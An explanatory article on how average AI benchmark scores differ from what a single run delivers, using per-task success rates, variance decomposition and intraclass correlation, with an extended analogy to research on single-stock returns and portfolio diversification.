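# Why average benchmark scores mislead users who get a single run of a model

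## What a benchmark average says about one run

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for grading the results. Laboratories, testing firms and academic groups use benchmarks to compare AI models, and they usually publish a single average score for each model over all the tasks. A model that scores 70% on a benchmark of software repairs completed, on average, seven in ten repairs. Buyers and ordinary users tend to read this score as a forecast of what the model will do for them. Whether the forecast is good depends on what went into the average and on the number and kind of requests the user has.

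### Tasks, runs and pass@1

A task is one item of a benchmark, such as a question to answer or a flight booking to change. A run is one complete attempt at a task by a model or an agent (a model with software that lets it use tools and act over several steps). Two runs on the same task can end differently under identical settings. Models usually choose their words partly at random, and even with that randomness switched off, small numerical differences in the hardware's calculations can change the model's output.

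So each task has a per-task success rate, the share of repeated runs on it that succeed. The average of these rates over the benchmark is called pass@1. With N tasks, m runs on each, and cᵢ successes on task i:

pass@1 = (1/N) × Σ (cᵢ / m)

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) shows that this is the same number as the mean score of m separate benchmark runs, where a benchmark run is one pass through the whole benchmark. It also reports that most papers on agents use only one benchmark run, in which case every cᵢ is 0 or 1 and the per-task success rates stay hidden. The average also varies between runs. One coding agent in the paper averaged 31.4% over ten runs of 500 software tasks, but its single runs ranged from 28.8% to 32.4%.

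Published scores are often averages of averages. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs each coding agent three times on each of 322 tasks. According to its *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, the firm averages the three runs of each task, then the tasks within each of three benchmarks, and then the benchmarks with equal weight. One benchmark has 66 tasks and another has 132, so each task in the first counts twice as much as each task in the second. A user's own work is unlikely to have that mix. The firm's broader index combines nine evaluations, with one to five runs per task, and the firm acknowledges in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* that the result may not apply directly to every use.

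Some averages also combine results from different wordings of the same question. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, asked a model each question in several equivalent phrasings, so their mean is the chance of success on a random question in a random phrasing. If a provider updates a hosted model partway through a long test, the score combines results from two versions.

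### Two models that both score 70%

Two imaginary models both have a pass@1 of 70% on a benchmark of ten tasks. Model A solves seven of the tasks every time and never solves the other three. Model B solves each task 70% of the time.

| What the user needs | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Success in one run on a random task | 70% | 70% |
| Success in one run on the user's own recurring task | 0% or 100% | 70% |
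| Five successes in five runs on the same random task | 70% | 17% |
| Five successes in five runs, with a new random task each time | 17% | 17% |
| At least one success in five runs on the same random task | 70% | 99.8% |

For someone who brings the same task every week, A either always works or never does, while B fails about three weeks in ten, without warning. One trial run shows them whether A can do the task but shows them almost nothing about B. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that accuracy alone cannot separate an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate.

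The 17% is 0.7 to the fifth power. Averaged over tasks, the chance that all k runs succeed is called pass^k, which is covered in its own section below. The multiplication is valid only if the runs are independent and the setup stays fixed. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking work, states the same caveat for its repeated-success figures. A also drops to 17% in the fourth row. The two models differ in the third row because the same task is repeated.

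Real models fall between A and B, and some strong ones are closer to A. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath et al., 2026) gave eleven agents four runs on each of 250 tasks of finding and repairing security flaws in real software. GPT-6 Astra had a pass@1 of 64.2%. It succeeded in all four runs on 138 tasks, failed all four on 68, and had mixed results on only 44, or 18%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.1%, with 132 tasks always solved, 52 never solved and 66 mixed. A model exactly like B, with a 70% chance of success on every task, would have mixed results on about 75% of tasks after four runs. Models also differed in how often their results varied in *ScienceIDE* (2026), which tests agents on scientific software. Gemini's outcome changed within three runs on 33 of 85 tasks, and Astra's on eight.

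However, a model with a true success rate of 70% on a task still has a 24% chance of succeeding in all four runs, so it may still fail some of the tasks it completed every time.

### One pass/fail run on a random task

The first row of the table holds for any pair of models with the same average, however unlike they are task by task. Suppose that the benchmark has N tasks with success rates p₁ to p_N, and that a user's task is equally likely to be any of them. The user makes one run, which either succeeds (Y = 1) or fails (Y = 0). The chance of success is the sum of each task's chance of coming up times its success rate:

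P(Y = 1) = (1/N) × (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) = p

For this user, the benchmark average is the probability of success, provided that the testers made enough runs to measure it precisely.

The average also fixes the variance, the usual measure of how far results scatter around their mean. Y can only be 0 or 1, so Y² equals Y, and the mean of Y² is p too. The variance is the mean of the square minus the square of the mean:

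Var(Y) = p − p² = p(1 − p)

With p = 0.7, the variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for both models. Model A's uncertainty comes entirely from which task comes up and model B's from how the run goes, but a user who makes one run on a random task cannot tell the difference. Because the result is pass/fail, p determines the whole distribution, including its skewness, the lopsidedness that matters so much for investors in the next section.

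Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, uses the same expression for the standard error of a pass/fail benchmark score, which is the square root of p(1 − p)/n for n questions. He assumes that the questions are random draws from a much larger population of possible questions. The user in the calculation above also has to assume that their task is a random draw from the benchmark, and most problems with averages arise when that assumption is false.

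### When the average misleads

A user's tasks may differ from the benchmark's. In the security tests by Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 64.2% of all runs, but in 79.5% of those on flaws in cryptography and the handling of secrets and 58.6% of those on Python software. Claude Opus 5.5 led overall but not on Python, so a team that maintains only Python code has no use for the overall ranking, except perhaps as a first guess. Users also seldom phrase a request as the benchmark does, and wording can affect the result. On a set of factual questions that invite common misconceptions, Faghih and colleagues found that two answers by Qwen-3 8B differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2% of the time when it was different.

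Which of two models with nearly equal average scores is better can depend on whether a user needs one right answer or needs every answer to be right. Faghih and colleagues compared 118 pairs of models whose mean success rates were within two points of each other. They judged each pair by two standards: at least one success over five wordings of a question, and success on all five. In 53% of the pairs, the better model changed with the standard. The starkest case was LLaMA-3 8B and LLaMA-3.1 8B, two older open models, on a test of general knowledge. Their means differed by at most 0.1 points, but LLaMA-3 was 10.0 points ahead when all five answers had to be right and 9.3 points behind when one right answer was enough. A student who can check answers and ask again should therefore prefer LLaMA-3.1, while a business that sends the same query every day without checking should prefer LLaMA-3.

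The p(1 − p) variance formula applies only when each result is either 0 or 1, so it fails when graders give partial credit. A model that always earns half marks and a model that earns full marks half the time and nothing otherwise both average 0.5, but the variance of a single run on a random task is 0 for the first and 0.25 for the second. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, the model Qwen scored 0.80 in one run of an expense-reimbursement task and 0.10 in another, so its average on that task describes neither run.

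Failures may also differ in how much harm they do. A success rate counts a badly formatted reply and a deleted file equally, as Rabanser and colleagues complain. A milder and more common case is the difference between a wrong answer and no answer. *AusClinBench* (2026) tested 28 models on current Australian clinical policy. Claude Haiku 5.5 declined to answer 20.4% of the questions and was right on 68.8% of those it did answer, so its overall accuracy was only about 55%. But it gave confident wrong answers on 24.8% of the questions, and ten models with higher accuracy did so more often. (Some of the declined answers may have been caused by the service through which the testers reached the model, not by the model itself.) A clinic that passes every declined question to a human might reasonably choose Haiku over those ten, even though they rank higher on accuracy.

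Finally, a user may depend on one deployment, meaning a particular version, provider, settings and tools. If that deployment performs worse than the one the testers used, all the user's runs are affected. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) reports a modest difference for Claude Haiku 4.5, which answered 79.8% of questions correctly through the programming interface that testers normally use and 76.1% in the public chatbot. A section below covers deployment effects.

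### Whom the average serves

The average is still useful to a laboratory that wants to know whether its new model beats the old one, because an average over many tasks is much steadier than any single result. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) tests how well agents can make whole programs run faster. Across three runs of the same agent, the standard deviation was 0.6 to 3.9 points for the average and 6.9 to 13.2 points for a given task. The top two agents always finished in the same order, and the same agent always came last. In *AgentLens* (2026), a test of coding agents, GLM-5.1's overall score had a standard deviation of less than one point on a scale of 100 over five benchmark runs, yet 16 of the 32 test cases behind that score passed in some runs and failed in others.

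A benchmark average varies little from run to run, but a single run can still rank two close methods in the wrong order. *ReasonBENCH* (Potamitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) ran ten methods of prompting a model 30 times each. On one set of questions, the best method outscored its nearest rival in only 77% of head-to-head comparisons of single runs. The mean is still the right statistic for a laboratory, which can estimate it better with more runs.

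A firm with many varied requests is in a similar position. Suppose it sends 10,000 independent requests, each drawn at random from the benchmark's kind of work, to a model with a 70% average, and loses $20 on each failure. It should expect 3,000 failures and lose $60,000. The standard deviation of the number of failures is √(10,000 × 0.21), or about 46, which corresponds to a loss of about $920. The firm can budget $60,000 and be nearly right whether the model resembles A or B.

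A large number of requests protects the firm only if the requests are varied, so that good and bad luck cancel out, as in a diversified investment portfolio. If all 10,000 requests are the same task, model A fails either none of them or all of them, and the firm loses either nothing or $200,000. Each failure must also cost the same amount. If one failure in a thousand costs a million dollars, the budget depends on how often that kind of failure happens, which the success rate doesn't show.

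People in the field have long complained that those who rank models and those who use them value different things. *Utility is in the Eye of the User* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2020) applied the economic idea of utility, the benefit a consumer gets from a good, to leaderboards, the public rankings of models by score. A leaderboard rewards only a model's rank. Practitioners also care about cost, speed and robustness, and they weigh these differently, so no single ranking can suit them all. The paper proposed publishing more figures beside the score and letting users re-rank the models for themselves. It meant figures such as model size and delay, but the same remedy applies to the spread of results.

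Unlike the firm, a traveller who asks an agent to change one flight has no other 9,999 requests to make up for a failure. If the request resembles the benchmark's tasks, 70% is still the right probability of success, and it is still sensible to pick the model with the higher average. But the standard deviation of the success rate is 46 percentage points for the traveller's single request, compared with less than half a point across the firm's 10,000. How much that matters depends on what happens after a failure. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, because a person reviews its work before it takes effect, but unacceptable when it acts alone. Similarly, a traveller can accept a 70% agent if they see the new itinerary before paying for it, but probably not if they discover a mistake at the airport.

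## What finance found about holding a single stock

The traveller with a single request is in much the same position as an investor who owns a single stock. Economists have found from long records of how such investors fare that the whole stock market's return is a poor guide to a typical stock's return.

### How single stocks compare with the market

The US stock market returned an average of 10.1% a year from 1926 to 2025, as Morrow reports in *The last century was great for US stocks* (2026). Treasury bills, which are almost risk-free short-term loans to the US government, returned 3.3%. At those rates, a dollar grows in a century to about $15,000 in the stock market and $26 in Treasury bills.

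*Do Stocks Outperform Treasury Bills?* (Bessembinder, 2018) covers all 25,967 common stocks listed on the three main US exchanges between July 1926 and December 2016. For each stock, it calculates the return from holding it for as long as it was listed and reinvesting the dividends. Only 42.6% of the stocks beat Treasury bills over the same months. The median stock lost 2.29%. The mean return was over 18,000%, and only 574 stocks, or 2.2%, exceeded it. With returns rounded to the nearest 5%, the most common result was a 100% loss.

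Half of these stocks were listed for seven and a half years or less. The exchanges removed 9,187 of the stocks, often because the price or the company's capital had fallen too low. Only 6.8% of the removed stocks beat Treasury bills, compared with 60.1% of those still trading in 2016. A buyer can't know in advance which group a stock will end up in.

Bessembinder also measured the gains in dollars. He defined a company's wealth creation as what its shareholders gained beyond what the same money would have earned in Treasury bills. The total for all companies was $34.8 trillion. The top five companies produced 10% of it, the top 90 produced half, and the top 1,092, about 4% of companies, produced as much as all the companies combined. Among the other 96%, the gains of 9,579 companies cancelled out the losses of 14,661. Bessembinder points out that some concentration was inevitable because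 companies differ in size and age and because luck alone produces a few big winners.

Since few stocks lasted the full 90 years, he simulated how a single-stock investor would have done over the whole period. Each month, the simulated investor moved all their money into another randomly chosen stock. Over 20,000 repetitions, this strategy trailed the market 96% of the time and Treasury bills 73% of the time. The mean return was 949,826% and the median was 9.5%. Because investment returns multiply, luck doesn't even out over 1,086 monthly draws the way it roughly would if the returns were added.

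The pattern has since become stronger. *One Hundred Years in the U.S. Stock Markets* (Bessembinder, 2026) extended the data to the end of 2025 and found a median return of −6.9% and a mean of 30,621%. The share of stocks that beat Treasury bills fell to 41.17%, according to Morningstar's *Why Most Stocks Aren't Worth Owning* (2026). Just 46 companies now account for half of the $91 trillion of wealth created, down from 89 in the data up to 2016. The pattern also holds outside the United States. *Do stocks outperform Treasury bills?*, a summary of Bessembinder's research by his university's W. P. Carey School of Business, reports that 57.4% of non-US stocks trailed US Treasury bills between 1991 and 2020, compared with 55.2% of US stocks.

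Petajisto (2023), in *Underperformance of Concentrated Stock Positions*, objects that the 2018 study counted every listed stock, so the smallest companies, called microcaps, heavily influenced the results. He left out microcaps, which most professional investors largely ignore, and compared the remaining stocks with the market over ten-year periods. The median stock still trailed the market by 7.9%, compared with 19.1% when microcaps were included, and 54.6% of the remaining stocks trailed it.

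Petajisto compares stocks with the market, not Treasury bills, so his results don't retest the 42.6% figure. Bessembinder's breakdown by size shows that, over a decade, 70.5% of stocks in the largest tenth by market value beat Treasury bills, compared with 36.6% in the smallest tenth. The claim that most stocks do worse than Treasury bills is therefore mainly about small companies and, as he also found, companies listed since the mid-1960s. But most large stocks still did worse than the market, with only 44.7% of the largest tenth beating it over a decade.

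### Why the mean is so far above the median

A standard simplified model of stock returns is the lognormal distribution. Let R be the return over one period, so that a dollar becomes 1 + R dollars, and suppose that ln(1 + R) follows the normal bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Then:

mean return = exp(μ + σ²/2) − 1

median return = exp(μ) − 1

The mean is higher than the median whenever there is any risk. The bell curve is symmetric, but the exponential function stretches its upper half and squeezes its lower half, which raises the mean but not the median. If μ is negative and σ is large enough, the mean return is positive even though the median return is negative.

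Bessembinder gives the example of a stock expected to beat Treasury bills by 0.8% a month. Its median monthly return falls below that of Treasury bills once the standard deviation of its monthly returns exceeds 12.62%. In his data, the standard deviation of individual monthly returns was 18.1%.

The gap also widens with time. If the periods are independent, μ and σ² grow in proportion to the number of periods, so the σ²/2 that separates the two formulas does too. With σ at 18%, the stock in the example has a mean gain over Treasury bills of 160% after ten years but a median loss of 63%.

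Compounding creates skewness even when the returns in each period are perfectly symmetric. Suppose that a stock either gains 20% or loses 20% in each period, with equal probability. After two periods there are three possible results:

| Path | Probability | Total return |
|---|---|---|
| Two gains | 25% | +44% |
| One gain and one loss, in either order | 50% | −4% |
| Two losses | 25% | −36% |

A stock that is equally likely to gain or lose 20% in each of two periods has a mean return of 0 and a median return of −4%, and its investor loses money 75% of the time. On $100, a second gain adds $24, because it is 20% of $120, but a second loss takes away only $16, because it is 20% of $80. The best result, +44%, is therefore further from the mean than the worst, −36%, so the most likely result has to be slightly below the mean to balance it.

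The effect can be extreme over more periods. Bessembinder simulated ten years of normally distributed monthly returns with a mean of 0.5% and a standard deviation of 20%. The mean gain was about 82%, but the median investor lost 85% and only one in five made any money. Real ten-year returns were less skewed than in simulations like this, probably because real months aren't independent and companies' risks change as they grow or shrink. But real returns are already skewed within a single month, partly because a shareholder can't lose more than the whole investment. Compounding therefore explains a large part of the pattern but doesn't fully describe it.

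### What diversification can and cannot remove

Suppose that an investor divides their money equally among n stocks. Each has variance σ², and each pair has correlation ρ, which is 0 if the two move independently and 1 if they move in perfect step. The portfolio's return is the average of the n returns, so its variance is 1/n² times the sum of n variances, each σ², and n(n − 1) covariances, each ρσ²:

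Var(portfolio) = σ²/n + (1 − 1/n)ρσ²

The first term represents the luck of particular companies, such as a failed product or a lawsuit, and shrinks towards zero as n grows. The second term represents what the stocks have in common, such as exposure to recessions and interest rates. It approaches ρσ² as n grows, so buying more stocks cannot eliminate it.

The middle column of the table below applies the formula with σ at 55% a year, typical of the individual stocks in a Swedish study described later, and an assumed correlation of 0.2. The last column comes from Bessembinder's simulations of randomly chosen portfolios. He weighted the portfolios by company size, so the two columns match only roughly.

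| Stocks held | Standard deviation of yearly return (formula) | Simulated portfolios that beat Treasury bills over a decade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 47.8% |
| 5 | 33% | 72.3% |
| 25 | 26% | 86.7% |
| 100 | 25% | 93.1% |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few stocks. Even with thousands, the standard deviation in this example would not fall below 24.6%.

Diversifying across stocks with the same expected return leaves that return unchanged, so a diversified investor gives up the chance of an enormous gain in exchange for a better typical result. This trade shows up in the skewness of the simulated portfolios but not in the variance formula, which treats gains and losses alike. Over one year, skewness fell from 6.99 for one stock to 1.08 for five and 0.10 for 25. Over longer periods some skewness remained, and fewer than half of the portfolios of any size beat the market, including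 45.4% of 25-stock portfolios over a decade. Bessembinder concludes that professional fund managers who hold few stocks should expect to trail the market more often than not, even before fees and without making any mistakes.

A portfolio can also lose its diversification over time, because the best-performing stocks grow until they dominate it. In *Small Rebalanced Portfolios Often Beat the Market over Long Horizons*, Farago and Hjalmarsson (2023) find that a small set of stocks regularly restored to its original weights can end up better diversified than the whole market bought once and left alone.

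The formula also applies to a firm that sends many requests to an AI model. The firm in the previous section had a standard deviation of only 46 failures because its 10,000 requests were independent. If the requests instead shared some causes of failure, such as a fault in the provider's software, and the correlation between any two results were just 0.05, the standard deviation would rise to about 1,026 failures, or $20,500. The expected number of failures would stay the same, but the firm's budget would be much less safe, and adding more requests of the same kind would hardly improve it.

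### Investors who hold too few stocks

Many investors own only a few stocks, even though diversifying is cheap. In *Equity Portfolio Diversification*, Goetzmann and Kumar (2001) examined more than 40,000 accounts at a large US discount broker from 1991 to 1996. The average investor held four stocks, and more than a quarter of the portfolios contained only one. At nearly every portfolio size, the investors' stocks were also more correlated on average than those in randomly chosen portfolios. Many of these investors had reduced the σ²/n term by buying more stocks but had ignored the correlation, ρ.

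Goetzmann and Kumar found no sign that the less diversified investors compensated by holding more mutual funds, which pool many investors' money in many securities. But they could only see accounts at one broker, and households may have owned other investments elsewhere. Calvet, Campbell and Sodini (2007), in *Down or Out*, had more complete data from Sweden. Because Sweden taxed wealth at the time, its government recorded every household's investments outside pension accounts, down to the individual security. Calvet and his colleagues studied a random sample of 100,000 households at the end of 2002.

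For the median household, about 55% of the variance of its risky investments was idiosyncratic, meaning that it was unrelated to movements in the world stock market and the household could have diversified it away. To estimate the cost, the researchers compared each household's expected return with that of a mix of cash and a world stock index with the same overall risk. The median household gave up 1.17% a year, and the worst-affected 5% gave up 5% or more.

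In dollars, the median loss was only $131 a year, because most households had small portfolios and kept much of their wealth in cash. Mutual funds also reduced losses, since 87% of the households with risky investments owned some. The size of the loss depends on the index used for comparison. This calculation used a world index hedged against currency movements, and compared with an unhedged index, the median loss was only 0.30%. The estimates also assume that investors earn no extra return for risks they could have diversified away. If that is wrong, some of these households earned such a return and lost less than estimated. A later theoretical paper, *Does Household Finance Matter?*, puts the direct loss at a similar 1.66% a year but argues that the full loss is greater, because poor diversification also makes households' spending less steady and affects investment and growth in the whole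 economy.

Poor diversification was a minor problem for most Swedish households, but the median hides a small minority for whom it was serious.

An investor who values a small chance of a very large gain may choose to hold few stocks, because diversifying removes that chance along with the risk. Bessembinder notes that this can be rational, and he cites Mitton and Vorkink's 2007 paper, *Equilibrium underdiversification and the preference for skewness*, among the evidence broadly consistent with the theory that investors accept lower average returns in exchange for skewness. Goetzmann and Kumar (2008) report that investors who favour volatile and skewed stocks are less diversified. They also find that poor diversification is associated with signs of overconfidence and trend-following, so a preference for skewness probably isn't the whole explanation.

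Holding a stock because it has done well can be expensive. Petajisto describes Emory University, which in 2000 had more than half of its roughly $5 billion endowment in Coca-Cola shares. The shares had already dropped about 30% from their 1998 peak while the market rose by about 30%. The university defended the holding by pointing out that it had beaten a diversified portfolio over the previous 15 years. Over the next five years, the shares lost another 25% relative to the market. More generally, stocks that were in the top fifth over the past five years trailed the market by a median of 17.8% over the next ten.

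### Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

A benchmark average resembles a stock index, and a user's single run resembles one stock in it. One run or stock can land far from the average, while the mean of many varied ones lands close to it, though shared causes limit how much the variety helps. The distributions usually have different shapes, because a stock can lose at most 100% but gain any amount, while scores have a ceiling, such as 1 for a pass/fail run.

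For a model that succeeds 90% of the time, nine runs in ten score 1, which is slightly above the average of 0.9, and one in ten scores 0, which is far below it. This is the reverse of the stock market. The buyer of a random stock will probably do worse than the index and may do enormously better, whereas the user of a strong model will probably do a little better than its score and may do much worse. The skewness of a pass/fail result with success rate p is:

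skewness = (1 − 2p) / √(p(1 − p))

The skewness is −2.67 at a 90% success rate, and the minus sign means that the long tail is on the side of the bad results. It is zero at 50% and +2.67 at 10%. AI results are therefore skewed like stock returns on tasks that a model usually fails.

A short trial tends to make a strong model look better than it is, because most of its runs go well. A user who tries a model that scores 90% on five random tasks has a 59% chance of seeing no failures. Most people who test it this way will overestimate its success rate, and a few will greatly underestimate it.

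The ceiling also means that a handful of tasks can't produce most of a benchmark's average. If the average is 70%, it takes at least 35% of the tasks to produce half of the total score, since no task can contribute more than 1, whereas 0.16% of companies produced half of the stock market's net wealth. In the security tests described earlier, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run on more than half of the tasks, so its median task score was 100%, well above its average.

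A result can be valuable out of proportion to its score, though, because only the score has a fixed maximum. A mathematician who runs a model on a hundred open problems, and can easily check its proofs, may sensibly prefer a model that nearly always fails but occasionally solves a hard problem to one that reliably solves the easy ones, much as some investors prefer skewness. In routine work, the gain is more often limited and the potential loss large. Suppose an agent saves $10 each time it processes an invoice correctly, but one run in 1,000 does $5,000 of damage. The typical run gains $10, but the average gain is $4.99. Such users need to know about the tail of the distribution, which finance measures with statistics such as CVaR, the average loss among a stated worst share of cases.

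### Long chains of steps

Separate requests add up, so good and bad results tend to cancel out. The steps of a single long task are more like the months of a compounding investment, because a failure at any step can ruin the result. If all the steps must succeed and they are independent, the chance of success is the per-step rate multiplied by itself once for each step:

| Steps | 95% success per step | 99% success per step |
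|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% |
| 5 | 77% | 95% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% |
| 50 | 8% | 61% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% |

If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, only 36% of its 20-step runs succeed, so the typical run fails and falls below the average, as the typical stock does. Most runs fail once a job reaches 14 steps for the 95% agent, or 69 steps for the 99% agent. Someone who has watched an agent do short jobs almost perfectly may be unprepared for how often it fails at long ones.

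The likeness to stocks is still limited. A successful 20-step run scores 1, only 2.8 times the average of 0.36, so there is no equivalent of the few companies whose gains accounted for the market's overall gain. The likeness also depends on the grading. If the grader gives credit for each step completed before the first failure, the most common result is all 20 steps and the median is 13, so the typical run is again above the average, which is 12.2.

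The assumption of independence matters even more. Suppose that an agent completes every step on 19 tasks out of 20 and fails every step on the other one. Its average success rate per step is still 95%, but it finishes 95% of its 20-step tasks, not the 36% that independence predicts. Models A and B differed in the same way. Agents can also correct their mistakes. If the 95% agent corrects half of its errors, its per-step rate becomes 97.5% and its success rate over 20 steps rises from 36% to 60%. It is therefore risky to predict an agent's performance on long tasks from its per-step rate alone, and better to test it on tasks as long as the user's.

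### What users can do that investors cannot

Past results are much more informative about a model than about a stock. Stocks that have recently done well tend to trail the market afterwards, partly because their prices already reflect the good news. Tasks have no price that adjusts this way, so a model's repeated success on a user's task is good evidence that it will succeed again if the setup stays the same. An investor can't test how a stock will do over the next ten years, but a user with a recurring task can learn a great deal from a few trial runs.

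Investors can spread their risk by buying a fund that holds the whole market, but the traveller can't exchange one flight change for a small share in 10,000 other people's. A company that offers the agent to many customers could come close to this by refunding those whose runs fail and covering the refunds from what it charges everyone. Without such an offer, the traveller can still run the agent again or ask a second model, but this diversifies the risk only to the extent that the attempts don't fail for the same reason.

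## Splitting a score into differences between tasks and between runs

Most models fall between the imaginary model A, which always fails the same tasks, and model B, which fails at random. An evaluator can tell where a model falls only by running every task more than once.

### The procedure

The evaluator fixes the model version, instructions, tools and settings, then runs each of N tasks m times. As before, the estimated success rate on task i is p̂ᵢ = cᵢ/m, and their average across tasks is p.

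A single pass/fail run on a random task has a variance of p(1 − p), as shown earlier. The law of total variance divides any such variance into two parts: the variance of the tasks' average results, and the average variance of the results within each task. If pᵢ is the true success rate on task i, then:

p(1 − p) = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − p)² + (1/N) Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The first term is the between-task variance, which is zero if the model's average score is the same on every task. The second is the within-task variance, which is zero if each task gets the same score on every run. All of model A's variance is between tasks, and all of model B's is within them.

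The evaluator doesn't know the true success rates, and luck makes the estimated ones look more different than they are. With two runs per task, model B would appear to have some tasks that it always solves and others that it never solves. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives estimates that correct for this:

within = (1/N) Σ p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ) × m/(m − 1)

between = (1/N) Σ (p̂ᵢ − p)² − within/m

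The correction matters most when there are few runs. In one of Wang's tests, which compared two models with five runs per question, omitting the correction produced errors of about 70%, even with 2,000 questions. Adding questions doesn't reduce this error, because every question has the same bias.

The coding test *AgentLens* reports enough detail to do the calculation by hand. It ran the model GLM-5.1 five times on each of 32 test cases, which paired 16 programming jobs with two simulated users, one neutral and one rude. Automatic checks passed all five runs on 15 cases, four runs on 4 cases, three on 4, two on 5, one on 3 and none on 1. In total, 116 of 160 runs passed, so p is 0.725 and the total variance is 0.199. The within-task variance is 0.128 and the between-task variance is 0.071. Almost two thirds of the variation came from repeated runs of the same case ending differently. Without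 the correction, that share would have appeared to be about half.

The same split works for partial-credit scores, with the variance of each task's scores in place of p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ). Benchmarks often have further layers, such as tasks grouped into subjects. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes free software from the UK AI Security Institute that estimates the variation at every layer together. The software uses results from similar tasks to stabilize the estimates for tasks with few runs.

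### Intraclass correlation

Statisticians call the between-task share of the total the intraclass correlation, or ICC:

ICC = between-task variance / (between-task variance + within-task variance)

It is 1 for model A, 0 for model B and 0.36 for GLM-5.1 in the example above. It is also the correlation between two runs on the same randomly chosen task, so it shows how much one trial run should change a user's expectations:

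chance of success after one success on the same task = p + ICC × (1 − p)

chance of success after one failure on the same task = p × (1 − ICC)

Suppose a model scores 70% and has an ICC of 0.5. A user who tries it once on a recurring task should expect an 85% success rate on later runs if the trial worked and 35% if it didn't. Both figures assume the task resembles a random draw from the benchmark.

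For partial credit, *PhysDesignBench* (2026), a test of engineering design, uses an equivalent formula:

ICC = (MS_task − MS_error) / (MS_task + (m − 1) × MS_error)

MS_task is m times the variance of the tasks' average scores. MS_error is the variance that remains after subtracting each task's average and any shift that affected a whole benchmark run.

Medical researchers have long used the ICC to check whether repeated measurements of the same patient agree. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues applied it to AI agents in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025). They made 64 runs on each of 165 questions from GAIA, which require tools and several steps of reasoning, and on 50 questions from FRAMES, which require facts from several documents. The table gives their results for two models with web search. The last column is twice the within-task variance, calculated from their published figures.

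| Test | Model | Accuracy | ICC | Chance that two runs on the same question disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA level 1 (easiest) | GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.56 | 16% |
| GAIA level 1 (easiest) | GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.77 | 11% |
| GAIA level 2 | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0.66 | 12% |
| GAIA level 2 | GPT-5 | 54.2% | 0.75 | 13% |
| GAIA level 3 (hardest) | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.30 | 9% |
| GAIA level 3 (hardest) | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.63 | 19% |
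| FRAMES | GPT-4o | 63.5% | 0.74 | 13% |
| FRAMES | GPT-5 | 77.3% | 0.50 | 18% |

Mustahsan and colleagues conclude from the level 3 results that GPT-5 is both more accurate and more consistent than GPT-4o. They advise developers to trust a gain in accuracy only if the ICC rises too. But GPT-5's level 3 results changed from run to run about twice as often as GPT-4o's. GPT-4o failed 93% of the time, so a user who always expected it to fail would usually have been right. Its ICC was low because it failed nearly every question, so the questions hardly differed in difficulty for it.

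The ICC is a ratio, so it can rise when the tasks differ more from one another, even if the runs become less consistent. It shows how well one run separates the tasks a model can do from those it can't. The within-task variance is a better guide to how often the result will change, and Mustahsan and colleagues recommend reporting it as well. On FRAMES, GPT-5 was the less consistent model by both measures.

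Their estimates also fell as they added runs. For GPT-4o on level 3, the ICC was 0.43 with two runs per question and 0.30 with 64. Their published formula for the between-task variance leaves out the correction for few runs, which is enough to explain a fall of this size. A high uncorrected ICC from two or three runs may therefore be inflated.

Programming tests have often produced higher ICCs. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, gave 16 models five runs on each of 99 recent programming problems. The ICC ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, with a median of 0.74, and on average a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems. Zhou and colleagues caution that few of the problems were of middling difficulty and that they ran the models at a setting with little randomness. For the security tests described earlier, the published counts imply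 an ICC between 0.74 and 0.81 for GPT-6 Astra and between 0.60 and 0.70 for Claude Opus 5.5. So even for these strong models, about a fifth to two fifths of the variation came from differences between runs of the same task.

How much results vary between runs also depends on the task. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) tested agents in many configurations on four tasks and found that 42% of setups, when repeated unchanged, finished in some runs but not in others. The figure ranged from 18% on one task to 72% on another.

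### When results vary more than simple chance predicts

If a model had the same success rate p on every task, the number of successes in m runs of a task would follow the binomial distribution, like the number of heads in m tosses of a weighted coin, with variance mp(1 − p). Real counts are more spread out, with more tasks at zero and at m than this distribution would give.

The beta-binomial model allows for this by giving each task its own coin. It first draws the task's success rate from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. It then tosses that coin m times. The parameters determine the quantities already introduced:

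mean success rate = α / (α + β)

ICC = 1 / (α + β + 1)

variance of the number of successes = mp(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1) × ICC]

When α and β are both below 1, most tasks have a success rate near 0 or 1, as with model A. When both are large, the rates cluster around the average, as with model B.

The table compares the two distributions with GLM-5.1's results in *AgentLens*. Both distributions use GLM-5.1's mean of 0.725, and the beta-binomial also uses its ICC of 0.36.

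| Runs passed out of five | Actual test cases | Binomial | Beta-binomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.7 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 4 | 9.2 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 4 | 12.2 | 6.4 |
| 5 | 15 | 6.4 | 13.6 |

The binomial predicts that about six cases would pass every run, and the beta-binomial predicts about 14. The actual number was 15. The beta-binomial should fit somewhat better because it has an extra parameter estimated from the same data, but the binomial is badly wrong about both how many cases pass every run and how many fail every run.

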